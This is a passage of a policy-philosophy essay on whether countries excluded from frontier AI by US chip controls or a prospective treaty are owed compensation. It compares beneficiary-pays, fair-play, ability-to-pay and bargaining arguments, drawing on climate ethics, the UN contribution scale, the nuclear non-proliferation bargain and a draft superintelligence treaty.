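The case for making beneficiaries pay is strongest when they gain from the exclusion itself. The same rule causes both their gain and the barred nation's loss, so the case doesn't depend on showing that a customer in Lisbon is responsible for the lack of a laboratory in Jakarta. These gains go to fairly few companies and governments, some of which have campaigned for the restrictions.

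This claim applies to few nations, though. Keeping Haiti out of frontier AI adds nothing to anyone's profits because Haiti was not about to compete. The poorest restricted nations would therefore get almost nothing under this version of the principle, and China would have the largest claim. Many people will find it absurd for the United States to pay China for having successfully held it back, but whether it is absurd depends on why the United States is holding China back.

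### Keeping the lead

American executives and officials say openly that they want to stay ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing accidents and misuse can keep up. He proposed independent evaluators inside each frontier firm, followed by coordination among firms in democracies and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

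According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei's condition for a slowdown was that democracies slow by no more than American companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, the Chinese projects could overtake them, and Amodei thinks China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He asked governments to withhold advanced chips from China, act against smuggling, and stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American models without permission. He wanted the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible" (NDTV, *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*). He repeated the condition in a second essay on 30 November, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

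Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports that China's state newspaper *Global Times* called the September essay a "Cold War playbook" for preserving Washington's dominance. Beijing would say that whatever the essay's merits. But an American critic, Karpf (2026), points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow, and that it was preparing to sell shares while advertising a potential market of 30 trillion dollars. Karpf's concern is whether the industry should regulate itself. For the beneficiary-pays principle, Amodei's sincerity matters little, because someone can honestly believe that a restriction is necessary and still make money from it.

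The best reply is that the lead itself makes everyone safer. Amodei made this argument in an early 2025 interview, reported in Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. If the United States and China were level, he said, nothing would stop either of them from pushing ahead, however dangerous the technology became. He wanted export controls to give the United States a two-year lead. It could then use part of that time to put safeguards in place without falling behind.

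If leaders do use their lead that way, much of what looks like a gain from exclusion becomes safety that everyone shares, China included. So it matters how much of the lead they use. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and behaviour. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones, so a six-week delay would use up about a fifth of the lead. That sets Anthropic back, but most of the lead remains. President Trump rejected the slowdown altogether. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". A government that thinks like this is keeping the lead for its own sake.

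ChinaTalk also argues that the United States could slow down without losing as much of its lead as people fear. Chinese companies save a lot of effort by following closely behind American ones, and without that help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held back new models, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. On this view, American companies already have room to be more cautious, which makes it harder to defend a larger lead as a reserve for safety.

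The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and to widen its lead at the same time. It cites a mathematical model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. In one scenario, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. In the model, that situation ends if the country behind becomes more worried about catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut. A model with four parameters can't settle what China would do, but it casts doubt on the idea that chip controls improve safety simply by producing a lead.

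Amodei's argument is about China and other authoritarian states. Brazil and Indonesia are democracies, and BIS's concern there is resale. American companies can't use the threat of Chinese drones to justify profiting from the absence of a Brazilian competitor.

### Whether there has to be a wrong

In Butt's example, the lucky farmer has to pay because the water reached her through an injustice. If American chip controls are really protectionism, his argument applies fairly directly, and even companies that never lobbied for the controls would have to hand over what they gained. But if the controls are a reasonable precaution, there is no injustice whose effects should be undone.

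However, people can owe money without having done anything wrong. If a bank pays a stranger's wages into your account by mistake, you have to return them. The Supreme Court of Minnesota decided a closer case for AI, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company*, in 1910. A steamship had finished unloading at a dock when a violent storm hit. The crew kept the ship tied there, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the waves threw it against the dock and damaged the dock. The court agreed that the crew had acted sensibly, since the ship might have been lost if they had cast off. It still made the shipowner pay for the damage, because he had deliberately saved his own property in a way that damaged someone else's.

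The case suggests a version of beneficiary pays that fits justified restrictions. Someone may be right to impose a loss on another person to avoid a greater one, and still owe compensation out of what he saved. If the United States blocks a Brazilian data centre because a Chinese company might rent it, the Brazilians resemble the dock owner, because they didn't cause the danger and the United States protects its lead at their expense.

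China's position is different. If the Chinese government would use frontier AI to threaten its neighbours, as Amodei fears, then its own plans are the reason for the restriction. A man who takes a gun from someone threatening him is safer afterwards, but he doesn't owe that person money for the gun. Bauschard replies that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it, since drones also need minerals, factories and trained engineers. So the United States can resist paying China only to the extent that it is right about the danger, which a tribunal would find very hard to decide.

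The comparison with the dock has a weakness, because the dock's owner had a right to the dock, whereas nobody has a right to buy American chips. A shopkeeper who refuses to sell a customer a ladder hasn't damaged the customer's property, even if the customer needed the ladder to mend his roof. This objection is serious where the United States merely declines to sell what American companies make. It is weaker where the rules stop others from selling, as when they bind chip factories that would otherwise make chips for an excluded designer. It fails completely for a treaty, under which a country gives up projects it could have carried out with its own engineers and money.

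### Safety as a shared good

The argument from fair play, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out in 1955, also needs no initial wrong. When people limit their freedom under common rules for a joint purpose, those who benefit from the limits owe them the same restraint. If a village agrees not to water its gardens during a drought, a villager who waters his lawn anyway takes advantage of everyone else's restraint.

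If 30 countries promise not to build frontier AI while the United States continues to build it, and Americans are safer as a result, then on Hart's principle the United States owes those countries its own restraint. It may refuse, or the 30 may prefer one experienced developer to none. In either case, a payment could replace that restraint. The argument doesn't require any earlier wrongdoing by the United States, because the unfairness would lie in benefiting from the others' sacrifice without contributing.

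A motorist can't charge others for obeying the speed limit, because they have to obey it too, and each gives up some speed in return for safety. If only some drivers had to slow down, the others would gain safety without giving up any speed. A restricted nation might charge for its restraint because other nations benefit from it without accepting the same restriction.

Fair play gives the best claim to a country that could have built a frontier model but signed a treaty instead, rather than to those who lose a contract to an American company. A country that the chip controls have stopped against its will has given something up too, though it never joined a common enterprise. Countries give pensions to wounded conscripts as well as to volunteers, which suggests that unwilling sacrifices can also earn compensation. China is under the controls too, but it is building frontier AI as fast as it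 can, so there is no Chinese restraint for others to benefit from. Haiti again has little claim, because its absence from frontier AI makes nobody safer.

Under fair play, almost every country would also owe something, including New Zealand and India, because almost everyone is a little safer. How much each owes depends on how safety is valued. If each person's safety counts equally and countries pay in proportion, India would owe more than 250 times as much as New Zealand. If countries pay in proportion to the wealth that the restraint protects, the gap would be much smaller. Hart's principle doesn't specify which measure to use, but the first would charge Indians as much per head as New Zealanders, which would be hard to defend to Indians.

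### Benefits that nobody asked for

The usual reply to the fair play argument is Robert Nozick's. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, playing records and telling stories. You have enjoyed listening from your window, and now it is your turn. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up your day, because people can't oblige you to repay them for things you never requested.

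George Klosko, who has defended fair play as a basis for political obligation, answers that some goods are so important that we can presume everyone wants them. People may have to contribute to protection from invasion, for example, even if they never asked for it. Protection from an AI catastrophe looks more like defence than like a benefit people could easily do without, such as a record played over a loudspeaker. But the presumption holds only if the restraint protects people. Someone who thinks that the danger is small, or that chip controls do nothing to reduce it, can deny having benefited.

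The same objection applies to making people pay because they benefited from injustice. In 1975 the philosopher Robert Fullinwider imagined a man whose neighbour has ordered a new driveway. While the man is away, an enemy of the neighbour tricks the workmen into paving the man's drive instead, and the neighbour gets the bill. Fullinwider used the story to argue that benefiting from a wrong is not enough to oblige someone to pay for it. Lukas Meyer and Dominic Roser similarly point out that nobody alive today chose to receive the benefits of past emissions. Laura García-Portela adds, in Mintz-Woo's summary, that these benefits can be so large, or so mixed into people's lives, that it would be unreasonable to expect people to give them up and unfair to treat them as keeping the benefits voluntarily.

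Christian Barry and Robert Kirby examine objections like these in "Scepticism about Beneficiary Pays" (2017). They accept that the sceptics have made important points and that some versions of the principle would be unsuitable for sharing out the costs of climate change, but they conclude that it is worth developing. A modest version can handle the driveway case. The man shouldn't have to pay the full price of a drive he might never have bought, but if the culprit has vanished and the drive has raised the value of his house, it seems mean for him to give the neighbour nothing.

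The objection that people shouldn't have to pay for benefits they didn't ask for has some force against charging ordinary AI users, and against charging New Zealand for safety it didn't request. It has very little force against charging frontier firms that lobbied for the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive publicly asked for tighter chip controls, so the company can hardly complain that the benefit was forced on it. Any companies that said nothing or opposed the controls could fairly ask to pay a smaller share.

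### Following the money

Mintz-Woo thinks the most basic problem is tracing the benefits, because oil profits aren't kept separate from other money. A company's profits go to shareholders, many of whom own their shares through investment funds without knowing it. Its wages go to executives and janitors, who spend them in shops, and the shopkeepers then benefit too. Even Page, who defends the principle, wrote that "all existing wealth is to some extent tainted" by the activities that cause climate change. If everyone is a beneficiary, the principle can't be used to identify who should pay.

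J. Spencer Atkins accepts something close to this conclusion and would treat everyone in the developed industrial countries as a direct or indirect beneficiary. Mintz-Woo objects that the beneficiary-pays principle then loses its advantage over polluter pays, since all those people could equally well be called polluters. Some beneficiaries have also died. Atkins would charge the living only what they would have owed if the dead were paying too, which leaves part of the bill unpaid. Mintz-Woo gives a better answer, arguing that the dead people's money went somewhere and that anyone who could trace it to them could also trace it to somebody now alive.

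Frontier AI has made fewer people rich over fewer years, and the companies still have their records. But the gains are becoming harder to trace. Anthropic was preparing in the autumn of 2026 to list its shares, and The New Indian Express puts its expected value at more than two trillion dollars. Once pension funds buy shares in such a company, a retired teacher in Osaka owns a small part of whatever it gained from the chip controls.

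Gains from exclusion are easier to handle because the claimant doesn't need to trace where the money went. The claimant has to estimate how much less the company would have earned if the excluded competitors had been in the market, and can then charge the company before it pays anyone else. Courts make similar estimates in cartel cases, when they work out what customers would have paid if the sellers had competed.

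The estimate would still be rough. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but only the part of that gap caused by the export controls is a gain from exclusion. Anthropic, in a paper describing two scenarios for 2028, attributes the democracies' lead in computing to American and allied innovation as well as to the controls. The difference in revenue also has several causes. The six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and 80,000 Hours gives as one reason that most Chinese developers give their best models away. An economist would also have little market data from before the controls, which began in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

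Strategic power is even harder to price. A government that can read its rivals' messages, or defend its power grid better than they can defend theirs, has gained an advantage, but not money it could hand over. It might instead give up some of that advantage, for example by guaranteeing the excluded countries access to the same defensive tools.

### Whether charging winners discourages useful work

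Mintz-Woo and Leroux object that the beneficiary-pays principle would remove the profit from making things like flood barriers and drought-resistant seed. Their alternative, "polluter pays, then receives", charges those who gain passively from climate change but not those who gain through their own efforts.

The distinction helps with AI too. An engineer who finds a cheaper way to train a model is an active winner, and so is a clinic that learns to use the model well. A levy on all the gains from frontier AI would fall on both. But when a frontier firm keeps a customer only because Washington has stopped a competitor from buying chips, the firm has done nothing to earn that customer. Economists call such income a rent, a payment beyond what it takes to get the work done, and taxing it discourages relatively little.

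One company can be both kinds of winner. Anthropic earns some of its revenue because its models are good and perhaps some because other models are missing from the market. It will naturally say that nearly all the revenue comes from the quality of its models. It might also argue that investors pay for expensive training runs because they hope the company will dominate the market. Governments accept this argument for patents, which reward inventors by keeping competitors out for a time. But a patent covers only one invention, which the inventor must publish. The chip controls protect a whole industry without requiring it to publish anything.

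Charging for gains from exclusion could also improve the restrictions. While a restriction makes domestic companies richer, officials have a motive to keep it after the danger has passed, and foreigners have a reason to doubt that there was ever much danger. If the proceeds went to the excluded countries, a government would gain less from needless restrictions, and people would more easily believe that the remaining ones were needed. Officials might then hesitate to impose a necessary restriction, but that seems the smaller worry as long as the payment takes only the profit from the restriction and leaves the government free to act.

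### When users in restricted nations gain too

If ordinary gains from AI create a debt, users in restricted nations owe part of it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an international fund compensates these nations by charging everyone 1 per cent of what they gain from frontier AI. Malaysians gain 20 billion dollars a year from foreign systems, so they pay 200 million. If the restriction deprives Malaysia of an industry worth a billion dollars a year and the fund covers the whole loss, the country receives 800 million more than it pays. But if the industry would have been worth only 100 million, Malaysia pays 100 million more than it receives.

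Only benefits that come from the restriction should count against a claim for the loss it causes. A leading state might go further and subtract the entire 20 billion from Malaysia's claim, so that Malaysia would never receive anything. But Malaysians could have used foreign AI without the restriction, possibly at a lower price. In injury cases, American courts similarly reduce damages for a benefit only if the same wrongful act produced it, and only if it went to the interest that the act harmed. Some of the 20 billion would also come from Chinese models that anyone can download free, and it would be strange to deduct that from a claim against Washington.

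However, cheap access to American models would count if Washington offered it as part of the same arrangement as the restriction. So would safety, which a restricted nation enjoys along with everyone else. If one of ten equal countries gives up gains worth 100 million dollars and thereby makes all ten equally safe, each country's share of the cost is 10 million. Under fair play, the other nine would together owe that country 90 million, and it would bear the remaining 10 million itself.

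## The case that those who can afford it should pay

Countries that are equally rich can fairly split a cost equally. But a payment of 10 million dollars would be trivial for Norway's government and painful for Haiti's. Under the ability-to-pay principle, that is enough reason to charge Norway more.

Caney applies the ability-to-pay principle to what he calls the remainder of the climate bill, the costs that the polluter-pays principle can't cover, including those caused by people burning fuel to survive. *International Law as a Basis for a Feasible Ability-to-pay Principle* (Kingston, 2021) sets out his reasoning. Either today's poor pay these costs, or today's rich do, or nobody does and the damage falls mainly on the poor of the future. The rich can pay "without sacrificing any reasonable interests", so they should. Caney compares them to a diner whose neighbour at the table suddenly falls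 ill. The diner should help if she can, even though she did not cause the illness.

The philosopher David Miller calls this kind of duty remedial responsibility. It is a responsibility to put a bad situation right, and it can fall on people who did not cause it. When Miller applied the idea to climate change in 2008, the bad situation was the human rights violations that unchecked warming would cause.

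The bad situation is harder to identify when a country can't build frontier AI. In the flooded building, the wealthy surgeon pays for the ceiling because the people below can't live under a hole. That doesn't mean she should pay a family for a bathroom it was never allowed to install. A Malaysian company that can't get enough chips loses profits, which is unfortunate, but few people would call that a violation of human rights.

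A restricted nation can make a better argument by starting from the catastrophe that everyone is trying to prevent. Prevention requires spending on things like inspections and secure data centres, and it requires some countries to give up the gains from building frontier AI. If states should share the whole cost, including these lost gains, according to their means, a country that has given up more than its share can ask the others for the difference. None of the climate writers makes this argument about AI, but it is a small step from Caney's.

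### An argument for people who doubt they owe foreigners anything

Many voters in rich countries would reject Caney's reasoning. They think they owe much less to foreigners than to their fellow citizens, or that countries are too unlike people for a comparison between the two to work. Kingston cites a 2020 American survey in which 41 per cent of respondents found it "very convincing" that spending tens of billions on other countries is irresponsible while the United States has severe problems of its own. The opposing argument was very convincing to 25 per cent. Among Republicans the figures were 64 and 7 per cent.

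Kingston therefore looks for a version of the principle that such voters, and the officials who answer to them, might accept. He starts from their assumption that states normally owe each other little. But he argues that when states agree on a common goal, especially in a treaty, they become partners in that one matter and need a fair way to split the costs. Otherwise each will hold back for fear of paying while the rest do nothing. He thinks polluter pays should come first where it applies, and that ability to pay is the natural default for the remaining costs.

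Kingston considers the opposite rule, under which the countries that gain most from solving a problem pay the others to help. For climate change, Bangladesh would pay the United States to burn less coal. He agrees with the philosopher Stephen Gardiner that this amounts to extortion. The equivalent for AI would be a poor country with badly defended hospitals paying American companies to slow down.

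Kingston also points to precedents. States founded the United Nations and then divided its running costs roughly by national income. In 1970 the General Assembly adopted a target for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of their national product in development aid. Neither arrangement works perfectly, but officials can cite them to sceptical ministers as evidence that countries have shared costs this way for decades.

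Kingston's version applies only to agreed goals, so it gives a country under the American chip controls no claim to compensation. Indonesia, for example, never agreed to help Washington keep chips away from Chinese companies. Kingston's version would apply to a treaty limiting frontier AI, because the members would share a goal and some would give up more than others to reach it.

Even then, the wording of the treaty would matter. Kingston concedes that his principle doesn't cover climate "loss and damage", the harm that happens despite efforts to prevent it, because governments agreed to prevent dangerous warming but never agreed to repair the harm it causes. Under the decision that accompanied the Paris Agreement, the article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. A country that gives up frontier AI is helping to prevent harm, so its costs look more like those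 of cutting emissions, but negotiators could also explicitly exclude payment for them.

A rich state could also escape its share by leaving the treaty. Kingston thinks this worry is exaggerated, because governments rarely abandon agreements that took decades to negotiate, and when he wrote, only the United States had left the Paris Agreement. The United States later rejoined, but President Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025. Losing one country out of nearly 200 is a good record for a climate treaty, but it would be a disaster for an AI treaty if that country were the United States.

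### How the United Nations measures what a country can afford

The UN has assessed what its members can afford to pay since the 1940s. The General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets each state's share of the regular budget for 2025 to 2027 "broadly according to capacity to pay". The method starts from gross national income, the total income of a country's residents and businesses, averaged over three-year and six-year periods and usually converted at market exchange rates.

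The UN Committee on Contributions' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) describes two adjustments that then help poorer countries. Countries below the World Bank's threshold for high incomes may deduct an eighth of their foreign debt from their income each year, on the assumption that they repay debts over eight years, though the actual average is about nine and a half. Countries whose income per head is below the world average, which was about 11,500 dollars in the data the Committee reviewed, get a further reduction of up to 80 per cent, which shrinks as they approach the average. Countries above the average make up the difference, which adds 13.6 per cent to their shares.

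Suppose a country has an income of 100 billion dollars and foreign debts of 40 billion. The debt adjustment lowers its income to 95 billion. If that leaves its income per head at half the world average, the second adjustment takes off 40 per cent of the 95 billion, so the country pays roughly as if its income were 57 billion.

Finally, the General Assembly limits each member's share. Every member pays at least 0.001 per cent, which came to 31,509 dollars in 2024. The least developed countries pay at most 0.01 per cent, and no member pays more than 22 per cent. Only the United States benefits from the 22 per cent ceiling, which shifted about 3.3 percentage points of the bill to other members in the Committee's 2024 calculations.

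The United States pays 22 per cent of the budget, China 20.004, Japan 6.930, Germany 5.692, the United Kingdom 3.991 and France 3.858. Together they pay more than 60 per cent. China's share rose by 4.75 points in the latest revision and passed 20 per cent for the first time (The Japan Times, 2024).

An AI treaty could borrow this scale, as the fund under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer already does. Suppose all UN members agreed to share the restricted nations' losses, and that these came to 100 billion dollars a year. The losses below are invented, but the shares come from the current scale.

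| Country | Loss from the restriction | Share of the 100 billion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 2 billion | 326 million | receives 1,674 million |
| Singapore | 1 billion | 479 million | receives 521 million |
| Norway | none | 653 million | pays 653 million |
| Haiti | none | 6 million | pays 6 million |

Billing Haiti would be absurd, but a treaty could exempt the poorest countries. The other results are fairly sensible. India, for example, would owe less than four times as much as New Zealand, despite its far larger population.

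The scale would also reflect some of the gains from AI without anyone having to trace them. If AI made Japan much richer, Japan's share would rise at the next three-yearly revision. The American share would not rise even if AI made the United States richer, because it is already at the ceiling. An AI fund would be better without a ceiling, because a ceiling would protect the country likely to gain the most.

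Any change would be contentious. Some members of the Committee complain that nearly a third of the relief for low incomes goes to 51 upper-middle-income countries. Others want income per head to count for more. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, and China reject any change designed to make developing countries pay more.

### Why Norway should pay

Mintz-Woo reports a first objection to the principle, that being able to pay doesn't create a duty to pay. A lottery winner could easily pay his neighbour's gas bill, but that doesn't mean he owes it. Caney answers that somebody bears the cost whatever we do, so leaving it where it falls is also a choice about who bears it. That is a good answer if the alternative is that poor people drown, but it is less persuasive if the alternative is that Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world, forgoes some profits. Kingston's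 version is less open to this objection because the duty comes from the shared undertaking, and wealth only determines how much each partner contributes.

Mintz-Woo also reports the complaint that the principle ignores where wealth came from. Equally rich countries would pay the same even if one cut its emissions early, another did nothing and a third made its money from wind turbines. Likewise, a country that grew rich selling software to protect hospitals would pay as much as an equally rich country whose companies raced to build dangerous AI models. Mintz-Woo's worry about discouraging useful work applies here too.

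The effect on incentives is probably small if the charge depends on national income. A Norwegian engineer with an idea for safer AI is unlikely to drop it because Norway's contribution to a fund might later rise slightly. The unfairness is more serious, but the remedy is to charge those racing to build frontier AI first and divide only the remaining cost by ability to pay, much as Caney's mixed principle does for climate change.

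Norway might still ask why it should pay anything, since it hosts no leading AI company and did not write the chip controls. The most natural reply is that Norway already pays 0.653 per cent of the UN budget, which funds political missions to conflicts it had no part in starting. It accepted that duty by joining the UN, and it has a vote on how the UN spends the money.

Norway has no vote on American export controls. If the United States could restrict any country it liked and make Norway pay part of the compensation, it would have less reason to keep the restrictions narrow. So a rich bystander should pay only for restrictions it has some say in, which again means a treaty. If Norway promised in that treaty not to build frontier AI, it would also be a restricted nation and could count its own losses towards its share.

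### Whether the money should go to malaria instead

Mintz-Woo reports a stronger version of the objection that being able to pay doesn't create a duty to pay. Even if rich countries have a duty to put bad situations right, they should start with the worst ones or those they can fix most cheaply, and these may have nothing to do with climate change. The obvious examples are extreme poverty and illnesses that are cheap to treat.

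This objection is even stronger against AI compensation. Climate change threatens many of the same poor people who suffer from malaria, but the countries that lose most from being kept out of frontier AI, such as China, are seldom the poorest. A government with a billion dollars to spend on relieving hardship would have little reason to compensate Singapore for a data centre it could not build when the money could buy a great many mosquito nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

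The argument that the rich should pay because they can relieve suffering at little cost to themselves supports aid, but not compensation for restrictions. Congo, which is on the American list of embargoed countries, has a strong claim to help, but that claim would be just as strong if the country were not on the list. If restrictions ever slowed growth in a poor country, that would be another reason to help it, as drought or civil war would be.

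A restricted nation can reply that debts don't compete with charity in this way. If four friends share a taxi and one of them pays the driver, another can't keep his quarter of the fare on the grounds that Oxfam would make better use of it, because he owes it to the friend who paid. Likewise, if countries have agreed to prevent an AI catastrophe together and Malaysia has borne more than its share of the cost, the others owe it the difference even if the money could do more good elsewhere. On this view it isn't odd for Singapore to receive 521 million dollars, because the payment repays a debt and doesn't depend on need.

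The reply works only if something other than wealth has already created a debt, such as a treaty, a danger the leaders caused, or a profit they made from keeping others out. The objection therefore defeats ability to pay as a reason for compensating restricted nations, but not as a way of dividing compensation that states already owe.

There is also a practical danger that governments would relabel existing aid as compensation. They already define aid broadly. In 2025 the main donors counted 23 billion dollars that they had spent on refugees inside their own borders, about 13 per cent of their total aid, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). If payments from a compensation fund also counted as aid, compensating Malaysia might leave less money for mosquito nets in Congo.

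### What rich countries are giving

Governments have endorsed ability to pay many times, but they do little to follow it when payment is voluntary, as it is with foreign aid. Aid from the main donor countries came to 215.1 billion dollars in 2024, or 0.34 per cent of their combined national income, according to the OECD (2026). After allowing for inflation and exchange rates, that was 6.1 per cent less than in 2023. In 2025 aid fell by another 23.1 per cent, the largest drop on record, to 174.3 billion dollars, or 0.26 per cent of income. The donors would have given about 470 billion dollars that year if they had all met the UN's 0.7 per cent target, which only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded.

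The United States cut its aid by 56.9 per cent in 2025, which accounted for three quarters of the overall fall in aid. The German broadcaster DW reports that the country is now the least generous of the 34 members of the OECD's aid committee relative to the size of its economy. Bilateral aid to the least developed countries fell by about a quarter. The OECD's figures for 2025 are preliminary, and it expects aid to fall by a further 5.8 per cent in 2026.

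At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires", as UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports. He proposed a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. In the speech as published by the United Nations, he describes that sum as less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. Aid shrank by more than 13 times the size of the proposed fund between 2024 and 2025.

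It is not clear how much money governments have pledged since, but some have offered expertise. The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* says that more than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for a separate UN network that will share knowledge about AI. The same summit reportedly produced more than 200 billion dollars in investment pledges and deals (Latif 2026, *What the India AI summit taught us*). Investors will expect a return, and there is no reason to think they will spend the money where people are poorest. Latif supports using AI in poor countries, for example to send farmers monsoon forecasts, but warns that donors might use such projects as cover for cutting ordinary aid.

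Compulsory contributions would probably raise more than appeals do, but collecting them can still be difficult. United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* reports a senior UN official's warning in 2026 that the regular budget had only enough cash to last until mid-August. The General Assembly averted the immediate crisis by changing the rules on returning money to members. A later United Nations summary still attributes the shortage to members that pay late, in part or not at all.

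Even if rich countries fully financed the Global Fund, they would not be compensating anyone for being restricted. The fund is meant to help developing countries use AI and build basic skills. Kenya could benefit from it as much as Indonesia, although the chip controls single out only Indonesia of the two. Singapore, which is restricted but rich, would presumably get nothing. Indonesia would still qualify for the fund's help if Washington took it off the list of restricted countries, so the leading states could not subtract that help from any compensation they owed Indonesia.

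## Payment as the price of agreement

The residents of the flooded building could settle the question of the first-floor bathroom without deciding who caused the danger, who gained from the ban or who is richest. They could ask the family what it would take to give up the plan. If the family wanted 5,000 pounds, or a key to somebody else's bathroom, and the residents thought a drier building was worth it, they could agree without anyone having to admit owing anything.

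Leading states could deal with restricted nations in the same way. A limit on frontier AI works badly if capable countries stay outside it, so leading states have a reason to pay others to join, even if the leading states have done nothing wrong. The size of each payment would depend on what the country could gain by refusing. Governments find a bargain easier to discuss than guilt, which is probably why the AI proposals that come closest to rewarding restraint take that form.

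### The nuclear bargain

The best known of these proposals is "Chips for Peace", a 2024 essay by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe. He proposed a coalition led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe AI, and act together to stop outsiders from undermining these aims. The shared benefits would help make up for the burden of regulation and attract new members.

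In 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a programme in which the United States offered other countries nuclear materials and expertise for electricity, medicine and farming, provided that they didn't use them for weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, turned the offer into a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament.

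The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered Sweden and Ghana the same right to civilian nuclear technology, although Sweden had seriously considered building a bomb and Ghana had not. It did not base the offer on what a bomb would have been worth to each country. O'Keefe's scheme would similarly provide mostly in-kind benefits, and a country would qualify by accepting the rules.

The nuclear bargain has lasted, and 191 countries have joined the treaty. But payment in kind can help a country build the weapons it is meant to prevent. India, which never signed, tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The danger is greater with AI, because one general-purpose model can help with both vaccines and weapons, whereas power stations and warheads are different objects. Dennis and colleagues add that the treaty's division between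 nuclear and non-nuclear countries has caused growing resentment. The non-nuclear countries have kept their side of the bargain and are still waiting for disarmament.

### What the leaders would be buying

The geopolitical case for sharing AI's benefits, as Dennis and colleagues set it out, covers several different purchases.

Payment can be the price of a country's agreement to safety rules. All countries may be better off if everyone follows the rules, but each may do better still by ignoring them while others follow them. A country with a small AI industry may also refuse to join because it fears that the rules would stop the industry from growing. Countries have more reason to join if only those that accept the rules get access to advanced systems.

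Payment could also buy an end to racing. A country that is behind may take risks to catch up because it expects the winner to take everything. If the leader credibly promises it a share of the profits, it may gain more by cutting its own investment than by taking risks to win. Sharing technology, however, can make racing worse, according to a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe that Dennis and colleagues cite. A country too far behind to bother racing may join in once the gap narrows. This is a reason to pay in money instead, although the recipient could spend the money on chips.

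Leaders may also share defences for their own protection. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data that helps them avoid satellite collisions, because debris from a collision would endanger everyone's satellites. For similar reasons, it might share AI that finds weaknesses in hospital computers. The recipients would not have to give anything up in return.

Finally, leading AI countries may pay for diplomatic support, such as help enforcing export controls against a rival. The United States needed the help of Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan to control the supply of chips to China. Such payments reward a country for helping to restrict another. If Washington rewarded Malaysia for policing chip resale, the money would be a fee for that service and would not settle Malaysia's claim for the data centres it couldn't build.

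### A draft treaty without payments

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the full text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like present methods.

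Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. These rules would apply to the United States and China too, so every member would be a restricted nation, and the United States would give up the most. Members couldn't complain that the leaders had exempted themselves, as they could under the present chip controls.

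Members could keep using AI chips under inspection, for example to run existing models, and could buy chips from one another with a presumption of approval. Chipmaking machines would be harder to get, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. The United States and China, the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, would both have to agree to each sale of these machines.

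Members would by default refuse to export AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. Those countries would also need authorisation for other fairly advanced chips, including many of those in phones. They could still rent computing power in member countries under the watch of inspectors, though Scher and colleagues say members could cut this off too. If any country tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage the project, and as a last resort bomb the data centres.

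Scher and colleagues call the freedom to own chips without provoking such a response an incentive to join. The strength of that incentive depends on a country's current access to chips. A presumption of approval would be a real improvement for a country whose suppliers now need an American licence to send it advanced chips. New Zealand, which is under no such restriction, would mainly be avoiding a penalty created by the treaty.

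The draft's fifteen articles provide no payment to any country for what it gives up, such as its hopes of an AI industry. Scher and colleagues discuss compensation only for people and companies. Governments might buy chips from their owners, or subsidise electricity for owners who move their chips to monitored sites. The American constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Governments might also reward whistleblowers, although Scher and colleagues worry that this would look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

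Executive Council members would pay for running the treaty, on a scale they would decide themselves. Other members would pay nothing towards this budget but would have no vote on it or on amendments.

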